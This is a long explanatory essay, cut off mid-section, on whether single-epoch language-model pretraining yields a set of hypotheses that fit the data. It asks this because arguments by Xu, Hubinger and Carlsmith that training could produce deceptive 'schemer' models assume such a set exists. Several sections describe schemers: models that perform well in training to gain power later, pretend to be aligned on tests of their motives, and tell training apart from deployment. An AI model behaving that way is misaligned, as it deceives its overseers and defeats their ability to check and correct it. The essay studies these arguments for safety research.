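# Single-epoch pretraining and the assumption that training selects among hypotheses that fit the data

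## Background: pretraining, loss and hypotheses that fit the data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. Developers make one mainly by pretraining, in which they run an enormous amount of text through the network and gradually adjust it to give a higher probability to the words that come next. They often use each piece of text only once, which is called single-epoch pretraining. Writers on AI safety have tended to use a different picture of training that is older than language models. In that picture, a learner starts with a large set of hypotheses, rejects every one that disagrees with the data, and ends up with one of the rest. Several arguments about whether training could produce AI models that deceive their developers start from this picture, so it matters how well the picture describes pretraining.

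### Predicting the next token

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a twelve-word German sentence that splits into 27 tokens. The network uses the tokens so far to compute each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

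Training needs a measure of how badly the network predicts, usually the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin explain that, for a single token, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The probabilities of all the other tokens drop out of the formula. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Take the textbook's running example, a text that begins "so long and thanks for", and let it continue "all the fish". The textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then, with "all" in place, gives "the" 0.77. Suppose that it gives "fish" 0.50. The three losses are

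−ln 0.44 = 0.82, −ln 0.77 = 0.26, −ln 0.50 = 0.69,

and their average is 0.59 nats per token. In general, for a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens).

The earlier tokens in this formula are always the real ones, even where the network gave a different token the highest probability. A loss of 0.59 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 1.8 (e^0.59) equally likely tokens. A token that the network gave a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats. The loss would be zero only if the network gave every actual next token a probability of 1.

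To lower the loss, developers use gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient.

If the gradient for a parameter is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.001, the parameter goes down by 0.0005. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of predictions. Course slides by the Princeton NLP group put the batch size at a thousand to a million predictions and the number of steps in the millions. Developers choose the learning rate and usually change it during a run according to a schedule. If the rate is too high, the steps overshoot, and *Undergrad NLP* (Tsvetkov, 2022) notes that learning takes too long if the rate is too low.

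An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. In the early days of deep learning, developers trained image classifiers for many epochs on small datasets. Text datasets for language models have grown so large that developers often have only enough computing power for one pass, as Aitchison (2024) points out in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*. In single-pass training, each example is used for only one update.

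A network trained on the same text for many epochs can reach a low training loss through memory alone. The training loss is the average surprise on the training text, while the population loss is the average surprise on fresh text from the same source. After fifty passes over one book, a network might predict that book almost perfectly but a new book by the same author rather poorly, so its training loss would be far below its population loss.

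Pretraining yields what developers call a base model, which continues text and is not much good at following requests. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore go on to fine-tuning, which is further training of the pretrained network on new and much smaller datasets. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages after pretraining:

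- In instruction tuning the data are tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. The network still learns by predicting tokens, but only the tokens of the response count towards the loss.
- Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the other less so.
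- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums. The network generates its own attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards attempts that earn a reward.

### Rules that fit four numbers

A small example illustrates the picture of training as elimination. Someone has in mind a rule that sorts the whole numbers from 1 to 100 into "yes" and "no". The learner considers eight candidate rules and receives four labelled examples: 16 and 64 are "yes", and 10 and 7 are "no". The middle columns of the table show how each rule would label each number. The last two columns hold probabilities, explained below.

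| Rule | 16 (yes) | 64 (yes) | 10 (no) | 7 (no) | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.20 | 0 |
| Odd numbers | no | no | no | yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Primes | no | no | no | yes | 0.15 | 0 |
| Numbers below 50 | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.15 | 0 |
| Numbers not ending in 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.05 | 0 |
| Multiples of 4 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.12 | 0.48 |
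| Powers of two | yes | yes | no | no | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Powers of two except 32 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A hypothesis is consistent if it agrees with every training example. *Machine Learning* (Mitchell, 1997) defines the version space as the subset of a hypothesis space H that is consistent with the training data D, where H is the set of hypotheses that the learner can express. In the number example, 16 eliminates the rules "odd numbers" and "primes", 64 eliminates "numbers below 50", 10 eliminates "even numbers", and 7 eliminates "numbers not ending in 0". Three rules survive, but they disagree about other numbers. 20 is a yes only under "multiples of 4", and 32 is a no only under "powers of two except 32". For a neural network, the hypotheses are the functions that it can compute, and each setting of its parameters gives one of them.

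The version space does not settle what to predict for 20 or 32. For that the learner needs some way to weigh the survivors, and Bayes' rule supplies one. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior probability P(h), its probability before any data come in. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability of the observed data if h is true. The posterior, the probability of h once the data are in, is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′),

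where the sum runs over all the hypotheses.

Suppose the labels are noiseless, meaning that the true rule determines every label. Then the likelihood is 1 for a rule consistent with the data and 0 for any other. Inconsistent rules get a posterior of zero. Each consistent rule gets its prior divided by the total prior of the consistent rules, which in the table is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.25. So the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and scaled up to sum to 1, in this case by a factor of four. The learner can now give 32 a probability of 0.96 of being a yes, and 20 a probability of 0.48.

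The data have not changed the relative odds of the surviving hypotheses. "Powers of two" was twelve times as probable as "powers of two except 32" before the examples, and it still is. A thousand more examples would not change that ratio, as long as 32 was not among them. *Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook by Mitchell, works through the case of a uniform prior, where every survivor has the same posterior, one divided by the number of survivors. In the table, each survivor would have a posterior of one third, so the contrived rule about 32 would be as probable as the natural one.

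The example is a variant of the number game, which *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2007) takes from Josh Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis. In the original game, the learner sees only positive examples. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, people tend to guess powers of two. Murphy asks why they do not guess even numbers, or powers of two except 32, when both fit the examples just as well.

Part of the answer is how the examples are chosen. If someone draws them at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule, a rule satisfied by k numbers gives n examples a likelihood of (1/k)^n. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two (Murphy counts from 2), so four examples favour powers of two by almost 5,000 to 1. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same principle in its model of the game. But the principle also favours "powers of two except 32" over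 the natural rule, by about two to one, because it covers five numbers instead of six. Only a prior that gives such a rule a low probability can reject it. In the table, the likelihood doesn't favour smaller rules at all, because the learner receives labels for numbers that somebody picked without regard to the rule.

Mitchell says that likelihoods of 0 and 1 are a special case. With only those values, one wrong label can eliminate the true rule, and if 16 is labelled yes once and no once, the version space is empty. The outcome may also be a matter of chance, at least as far as the learner can tell. Mitchell's example is a group of patients with the same symptoms, of whom 92% survive. No yes-or-no rule about symptoms fits them all, and the best hypothesis gives each a 0.92 probability of survival. The likelihood of such a hypothesis lies between 0 and 1, so the data make hypotheses more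 or less probable without eliminating them.

A language model's predictions are of this kind. They also connect loss to likelihood, because the losses over all the tokens of a text add up to −ln P(D | h). The total loss is zero when the likelihood is 1 and infinite when the likelihood is 0.

### Deceptive models

A deceptive model, or schemer, performs well in training as a means to a different goal, which it will pursue later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a narrower definition, in which the model performs well specifically to gain power later for itself or other AIs. According to Carlsmith, such a model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about what happens after the period over which training shapes its behaviour, and expect that good performance now will serve that longer-term goal.

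Carlsmith avoids the term "deceptive alignment" because people use it for several different things, including any AI that pretends to have safer motives than it does. A schemer may not even look well-behaved, because it aims at reward and will behave badly if the training process rewards bad behaviour by mistake.

If a schemer and a model with the goal its developers intended both do what training rewards on every training example, the examples cannot distinguish them, just as the four labelled numbers could not distinguish "powers of two" from "powers of two except 32". Here the counterpart of 32 is some later situation, perhaps one in which the model could act and no one could stop it.

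But the comparison makes testing a model's motives look easier than it is. Anyone who suspects the strange rule about numbers can check by asking about 32. Carlsmith points out that a schemer would pretend to be aligned on the tests meant to reveal its motives, so a test helps only if the model cannot distinguish it from a real opportunity to act on them.

This is why someone would ask which of the surviving hypotheses training selects. If behaviour in training does not answer that, the answer has to come from looking inside the network or from an argument about inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data makes a training process prefer one solution to another. In the number game, the prior was the inductive bias. The best-known arguments for expecting deceptive models are about inductive bias, and they consider which kinds of model are more numerous, or simpler, among those that do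 well in training.

All of that assumes there is a set of hypotheses that fit the data. The number game had one because the learner could take as long as it needed to check eight definite rules against four certain labels. Pretraining text is partly unpredictable, and a run normally ends when the computing budget runs out, even though further training would still lower the loss. Does a set of fitting hypotheses exist for a model that trains on most of its data once and stops early? If not, what should arguments about deceptive models use instead?

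## How arguments about deceptive models use the set of fitting hypotheses

Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020) openly assumes exact fit. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on one batch at a time. Xu writes that a model reaches zero loss in the limit of training, and that training then ends. By that point the model is explicitly optimising for the training objective, but it could have various reasons for doing so. Xu therefore asks how likely a model is to be deceptive if it is picked at random from all the models that optimise for that objective.

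The objective is supposed to be fairly complicated, closer to predicting the next token than to always outputting 5. Next-token prediction is an awkward example because zero loss would require certainty about every token. "Zero" could charitably mean the lowest loss that any model could reach. The models at that minimum would then replace the version space, but someone would have to show that real training runs reach it.

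Xu distinguishes three ways a model can pursue the training objective. An internally aligned model has the objective as its own final goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of pursuing whatever the objective is, so it learns the objective and follows it. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal and pursues the objective as a means to it. Very few goals are equal to the training objective and few reliably point to it, but many could give a model a reason to pursue it as a means, so a model picked at random would probably be deceptive. Xu borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do what the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to go to heaven. Only Jesus fits the first description and few people fit the second, but anyone who shared Pascal's beliefs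 about God could fit the third.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) compares the same three classes and assumes that all of them perform perfectly in training. He supposes that developers keep adding examples that expose wrong goals, until a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. A deceptive model understands this as well as an aligned one does, so the two behave alike in training.

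Which of the fitting models training produces depends partly on path dependence, the degree to which the final model depends on the route training takes. Hubinger considers both high and low path dependence, and leans slightly towards low. The arguments for the high case are about the training process itself, and come later. In the low case, training amounts to finding "the simplest model that fits the data", whatever route it takes.

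To compare the classes for simplicity, Hubinger treats a model as a picture of the world, a search procedure and a goal. All three classes need much the same picture and search procedure, so they differ in the goal. An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective, which takes more code as the objective gets more complicated. A deceptive model can store a short goal, such as getting gold coins in the long run, and work out the training objective as it runs. This extra reasoning makes it slower, which Hubinger counts against deceptive models.

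Carlsmith uses high reward instead of zero loss and sorts the models a little differently, but the counting is similar. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer with high reward must value the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it cared about them over the long term. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has doubts about it.

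### A ratio of prior probabilities

These arguments share a form that can be written with the symbols of the number example. Let V be the version space, S the set of deceptive hypotheses and P the prior. If training picks from V according to the prior, then

P(deceptive | D) = P(S ∩ V) / P(V),

which is the total prior of the deceptive members of the version space divided by the total prior of all its members. The same calculation gave "powers of two except 32" a posterior of 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. In the strict counting argument the prior is uniform, so the ratio is simply the number of deceptive members over the number of members. In Hubinger's simplicity argument the prior favours short programs.

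The ratio is the chance of getting a deceptive model only if four premises hold:

1. The version space is not empty, so at least one model that the network can express fits all the training data.
2. Training reaches the version space, so the final model is one of its members.
3. Deceptive and aligned models are both in the version space, so they tie on the training data.
4. The choice among the members follows the prior.

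Carlsmith's main doubt is about how training chooses among the models that fit the data. Counting those models gives the right answer only if training is equally likely to produce each one, and whole classes of model may differ in ways that affect how likely training is to produce them. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants is a poor guide to where he had dinner.

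Another of Carlsmith's examples depends on whether schemers and non-schemers fit the data equally well. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals (about 10^30) for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps could overcome those odds, and a large run may have more than a million. But this works only if training favors non-schemers, perhaps because schemers waste effort on plotting and do slightly worse. If both kinds of model fit the data exactly, more data of the same sort would not change their relative odds, as with the rule about 32.

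Carlsmith does give some weight to a hazier version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal, but it contributes to an estimate of about 25% that scheming would result if developers used today's basic methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation. The argument requires that schemers do well in training, but not that any model fit the data exactly. Because it gives no ratio of schemers to non-schemers, it is hard to say how far the 25% should move if one of the premises fails.

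### Functions, programs and parameters

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same counting argument would imply that neural networks memorise their training data and learn nothing general. There are far more ways to memorise the data than to generalise from it, because only a network that generalises has to give the right answers on new inputs.

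Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 10,000 × 10,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

Nearly all of these functions are useless, because only one in 19,999 gives the right sum on any given new problem. Yet the network generalised to new problems.

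Networks can express functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy, and the bad networks were often close to the good ones in parameter space.

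Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which says to give all outcomes the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The principle works for the six faces of a die, but not for all the orientations in which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never stand on a corner. Their addition example refutes the assumption that training chooses uniformly among the functions that fit, but not the assumption of exact fit, because even the useless adders get all 992 problems right. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

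Hubinger answered in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that one should count programs instead of functions. In this count, a coin toss decides every bit of an endlessly long program. A rule that takes n bits to write down has probability 2^−n, whatever bits follow it. As an invented example, if a program for addition takes 20 bits and a lookup table takes 40 bits plus some more for its arbitrary answers to new problems, all the lookup tables together have a probability of 2^−40, about a millionth of the probability of addition. This count predicts that networks will generalise.

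A simplicity prior can favour deceptive models even if each deceptive goal is more complex than the aligned goal. Suppose an aligned goal takes 30 bits to specify, which gives it a probability of 2^−30. Suppose also that each deceptive goal takes 35 bits, with 20 to make the model care about the long term and 15 to specify what it cares about. Each deceptive goal is then less probable than the aligned goal, but there are 2^15 of them, so their total probability is 2^−20, about a thousand times that of the aligned goal. Hubinger's argument only requires the part common to every deceptive goal to be shorter than the aligned goal.

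Nobody has measured these lengths in a real network. One of the essay's authors replied that there was no reason to expect such reasoning about programs to carry over to neural networks, though a count of parameters would be easier to take seriously. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, had already objected to a claim in the other direction, that a model which searches for ways to reach a goal must be more complex than a hypothesis that only describes the world. Demski argued that no one knows how to establish such a lower bound, and if that is right, neither side can calculate the ratio.

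Carlsmith also replied under Belrose and Pope's essay, defending the count as a starting point for someone who knows little else. In his analogy, learning that Bob goes golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses hardly changes where he probably eats. Likewise, networks' tendency to generalise would be evidence against schemers only if it came from a preference that also counts against schemers. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, but that may favour schemers. Hubinger goes further, saying that the lack of memorisation is the entire reason to expect deceptive models, since deception could be a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

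### Two kinds of evidence from small datasets

A count of parameter settings has the advantage of being testable, and Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Hubinger cites their line of work as evidence for low path dependence. Mingard and colleagues define the prior of a function as the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. They treat the labels as noiseless, so their posterior is the prior restricted to the version space, as in the number example.

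In the main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers started from random parameters, trained until the network classified all 10,000 images correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They did this a million times. Their procedure discards any run that fails to reach 100% training accuracy within a set number of steps. Each pattern of answers on the test images counted as one function, so 2^100 functions fitted the training data. They also estimated the posterior without gradient descent, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates a very wide network with random parameters.

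The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for each function were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for images of clothing, film reviews and a set of 301 measurements of the ionosphere. Settings such as batch size made smaller differences.

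This is good evidence that the choice within a version space roughly follows the prior. It also explains how a network can avoid the useless adders, because random parameters produce some functions vastly more often than others. But the researchers kept only runs that reached the version space, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a run that never gets there. The researchers also counted two networks as the same function whenever they agreed on the 100 test images, so they would not have distinguished a schemer from an aligned model if the two differed only in some rare situation.

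Hubinger's other example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns the general rule much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to work out the other half from how the symbols were related in the training equations. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only near a million. Hubinger takes grokking to suggest that training ends at the same precise algorithm whatever happens earlier.

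The network moved from memorising to the general rule while its training accuracy stayed close to perfect, so something besides accuracy must have favoured the rule. On a related task, Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to training. That looks like an inductive bias acting within the version space.

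But generalising took a great deal of repetition. The division table has 9,312 equations, half of them in the training set. At the experiments' usual batch size of 512, a million steps would use each training equation about 110,000 times. If the run had stopped at 10,000 steps, the network would only have memorised its half of the table. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never got beyond memorising within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. So the end point is less inevitable than Hubinger's account suggests.

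Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of data where Power and colleagues had found it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. In each case, though, the learner does well on its training data long before it generalises. Both of Hubinger's examples of low path dependence therefore come from networks that fitted small datasets exactly or almost exactly, which makes them weak evidence about a network that sees most of its text once.

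### When a higher prior is enough

If all four premises hold, is a deceptive model with a higher prior than the true model enough to cause trouble? This question came up in the comments on Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post about a learner that imitates a human and asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. Cohen assumes that the true model of the human has a prior above zero.

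One commenter thought that this assumption would not help if a deceptive model had a higher prior and looked the same in training. The commenter was assuming a learner that keeps only the most probable hypothesis, which seemed a better description of SGD than a learner that weighs all the hypotheses. Another commenter replied that a deceptive model also needs a way to distinguish training from later use. If later situations come from the same distribution as those in training, the model cannot behave well only in training. The first commenter agreed that this was the difficulty, but doubted that anyone could prevent a competitive system from distinguishing the two.

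The prediction can reverse depending on whether training finds the simplest model that fits the data or draws a fitting model at random in proportion to its prior. With the invented numbers above, the simplest model has the aligned goal, with a prior probability of 2^−30 against 2^−35 for each deceptive goal. A random draw, however, would be deceptive about 999 times in 1,000. Hubinger thinks the simplest deceptive goal is probably also simpler than the aligned goal, in which case both methods favour deception.

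Another comment under Cohen's post sketches a learner that guards against malign hypotheses by asking a human questions. It makes yes-or-no predictions by a vote of the surviving hypotheses, weighted by their priors. If the vote is split and the margin is at most ε, an upper bound on the total prior of the malign hypotheses, the learner asks the human. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining prior. Once little more than ε is left, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis, and every hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, the lowest prior the true hypothesis could have. The learner asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total.

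The second term compares the prior of the bad hypotheses with that of the true one, much like the ratio for deceptive models. One commenter thought there was a significant probability that this term is 2^100 or more, which would mean far too many questions. The sketch also assumes that hypotheses make definite predictions, so a single mistake eliminates them.

### Pretraining and online learning

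Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith is mainly worried about pretraining. If forced to bet, Hubinger would guess that pretraining alone will not make language models deceptive, chiefly because predicting the world is a simple objective. Fine-tuning a model to win human approval could give it a much more complicated objective. Carlsmith's 25% estimate applies to goal-directed models after training on diverse, long tasks in the real world. So if pretraining has no version space, that alone does not refute either of them, but it removes one reason for treating the network that enters fine-tuning as the simplest one that fits its data.

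A listener asked Hubinger about online learning, in which a model can influence its own future training. Hubinger replied that the situation is basically the same, because at some point people will use the model where it could do something catastrophic before any feedback could correct it. Online learning has no obvious boundary between training and deployment, but Hubinger places it at that point and says deceptive and aligned models do equally well until then. Wherever the boundary falls, though, a model updated only once on each example may not fit all the examples it saw before the boundary.

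## Why no network fits a pretraining corpus exactly

The ratio of prior probabilities gives the chance of a deceptive model only if training produces a network that fits all the training data. In pretraining, an exact fit would mean a loss of zero on every token of the corpus. No network can achieve this on real text, because the same words often have more than one continuation.

### Text with more than one continuation

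Suppose ten documents in a corpus begin "The forecast for tomorrow is", and the next word is "sunny" in six of them and "wet" in four. The tokens so far are the same in all ten documents, so the network has to make the same prediction each time. The best prediction gives "sunny" 0.6 and "wet" 0.4, with an average loss of

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats.

A network that gave "sunny" a probability of 1 would have zero loss on six documents and infinite loss on the other four. Similarly, no rule in the number game fits all the data if 16 is labelled "yes" once and "no" once.

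Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the population loss into two parts. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the network's, then

L(q) = average entropy of p + average KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy of p is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is 0.67 nats in the example above. The average entropy over all contexts is the irreducible loss. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using q instead of p, and its average over all contexts is the excess loss, which is zero only if q equals p. A network that gave "sunny" and "wet" 0.5 each would have a loss of 0.69 nats, of which 0.02 would be excess.

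On its own training text, a network can get below the irreducible loss by memorising. A few hundred words into a document, the tokens so far usually form a sequence that occurs nowhere else in the corpus. A network that recognised the sequence could recall the next token with near certainty, even if that token could not be predicted any other way. Memorising does not help with the forecasts, because the ten openings are identical, so even a network with unlimited memory would have some loss left. But such openings are a small part of a corpus, and someone who sees training as elimination could reasonably ignore them. Could a network memorise nearly everything else?

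### How much a network can memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured networks' capacity to memorise by training them on random text, which has no patterns to learn. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704. The loss after training measures how many more bits are needed to reconstruct the dataset using the network, and the network has memorised the rest. As the datasets grew, the memorised amount rose and then levelled off at the network's capacity.

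The networks were small GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and they could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters memorised 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 random sequences. These are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may miss better ways of storing the data.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* has the figures for a comparison with a large pretraining run. Its base model, MAI-Base-1, has 962 billion parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase of pretraining. Suppose that an average token contains only 1 bit that the earlier text does not predict, and that the network has to memorise only that bit. Then

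capacity: 962 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 3.5 trillion bits,

needed: 30 trillion tokens × 1 bit = 30 trillion bits.

The corpus is nearly nine times too large.

But some of the 30 trillion tokens are repeats, and a network needs to memorise a repeated text only once. Microsoft AI trained on its code a little over twice on average and on its mathematical texts about five times, but used only about half of its web text. Across all kinds of text, this adds up to at most 17 trillion different tokens. That is still almost five times too many for the network to memorise, unless the average token had only about 0.2 unpredictable bits.

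One bit per token is probably too low for ordinary prose. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss on recent web text at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. At roughly four bytes per token for English, that is about 1.8 bits per token. Code is more predictable. MAI-Base-1 had a loss of 0.244 bits per byte on held-out code, or about 1 bit per token at the same rate, and the irreducible loss must be lower.

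The capacity per parameter is less certain, since even the largest network in the experiment was 48,000 times smaller than MAI-Base-1. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts published estimates at 2 to 4 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity simply grows in proportion to size. They trained networks on random facts and found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each new entity also added a row to the table of token embeddings, which held 99% of the parameters in the largest case. When they counted every parameter, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off.

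A network also cannot store more bits than its parameters take up. MAI-Base-1 computes with at most 16 bits for nearly all of its parameters, or about 15.4 trillion bits in total. Even if it used all of them for memory, it would fall slightly short of 17 trillion. Real networks store far less than this limit allows. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

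MAI-Base-1 is also a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain 512 alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token, so only 34.7 billion parameters are active at a time. Morris and colleagues measured ordinary networks, in which every parameter is active. The calculation above counts all 962 billion parameters, and *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) supports this choice. It proves that a mixture of experts can memorise a set of examples with a total number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of examples, while using only a fraction of those parameters on each example. If only the active parameters counted, the capacity would be 0.12 trillion bits.

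Finally, the networks in these experiments reached their capacity by seeing the same data many times. According to Basareh and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. In the experiments with random sequences, the network trained on the largest dataset went through its 8 million sequences about 250 times, yet memorised only a little over half as many bits as networks of the same size did from smaller datasets. MAI-Base-1 saw most of its text once or twice, so it probably memorised much less than its capacity.

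A network can still memorise parts of its corpus. Before a later phase of training, Microsoft AI limited further use of the sources that seemed highly memorised by the end of pretraining. But under any plausible assumptions, the whole corpus is too large for the network to memorise, unlike small fine-tuning datasets.

### The lowest loss and the loss reached

On the charitable reading of Xu's argument, training only has to reach the lowest possible loss. To see how close it comes, it helps to have a formula for the loss. The best-known one comes from researchers at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and described their final losses by

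L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the further loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss that remains because training was finite. The other letters stand for constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

They then trained a network called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula gives it a loss of

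1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token.

These constants are now of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 caused part of the misfit. The original researchers confirmed that the program that chose the constants had also stopped too early. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The table shows how each version divides up Chinchilla's loss.

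| Constants | Irreducible | From limited size | From limited training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by no more than 0.05 nats, but the correction moves much of the excess loss into the irreducible part. With the corrected constants, the lowest loss for a network of Chinchilla's size is 1.82 + 0.08 = 1.90 nats per token, and Chinchilla finished training 0.075 nats above that. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, the gap adds up to 75 nats, so a network at the minimum would typically give the whole document a probability about 10³² times higher than Chinchilla does.

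More data closes this gap very slowly. Chinchilla would need 6.6 times as many tokens, or about 9 trillion, to halve it, and around 760 trillion to reduce it to a tenth. The loss predicted by the formula stays above the minimum for any finite number of tokens.

Later fits show how much the constants depend on the circumstances. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text but as much computation as they liked. They repeated the text up to 16 times, used much stronger weight decay than usual, and got

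L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. The 3.43 is the limit for ever larger networks on this small dataset, and it is far from the irreducible loss of text. When they averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks, the limit fell to 3.34, and better settings brought it down to 3.27. So a constant at the front of such a formula can look like a property of language when it partly reflects the amount of data and the method of training.

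Very different constants can also fit the same training runs about equally well. For four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative fits at least as good as the one from the standard procedure. Depending on the fit, the predicted computation needed for a much larger run to reach a given loss varied by factors of 14 to 146. Leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit also changes the other constants. For the Pythia family of models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports an almost twofold change in the fitted exponent.

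The second decimal place of any estimate of E is therefore unreliable. The argument here depends only on E being above zero, which follows from the unpredictability of text, and on the loss still falling when training stops.

### Two meanings of "undertrained"

Developers stop training while the loss is still falling because this makes better use of their computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the way to reach the lowest loss with a fixed amount of computation is to train a very large network and stop "significantly short of convergence", the point at which further training no longer helps. Such a network is undertrained, meaning that more training would still lower its loss.

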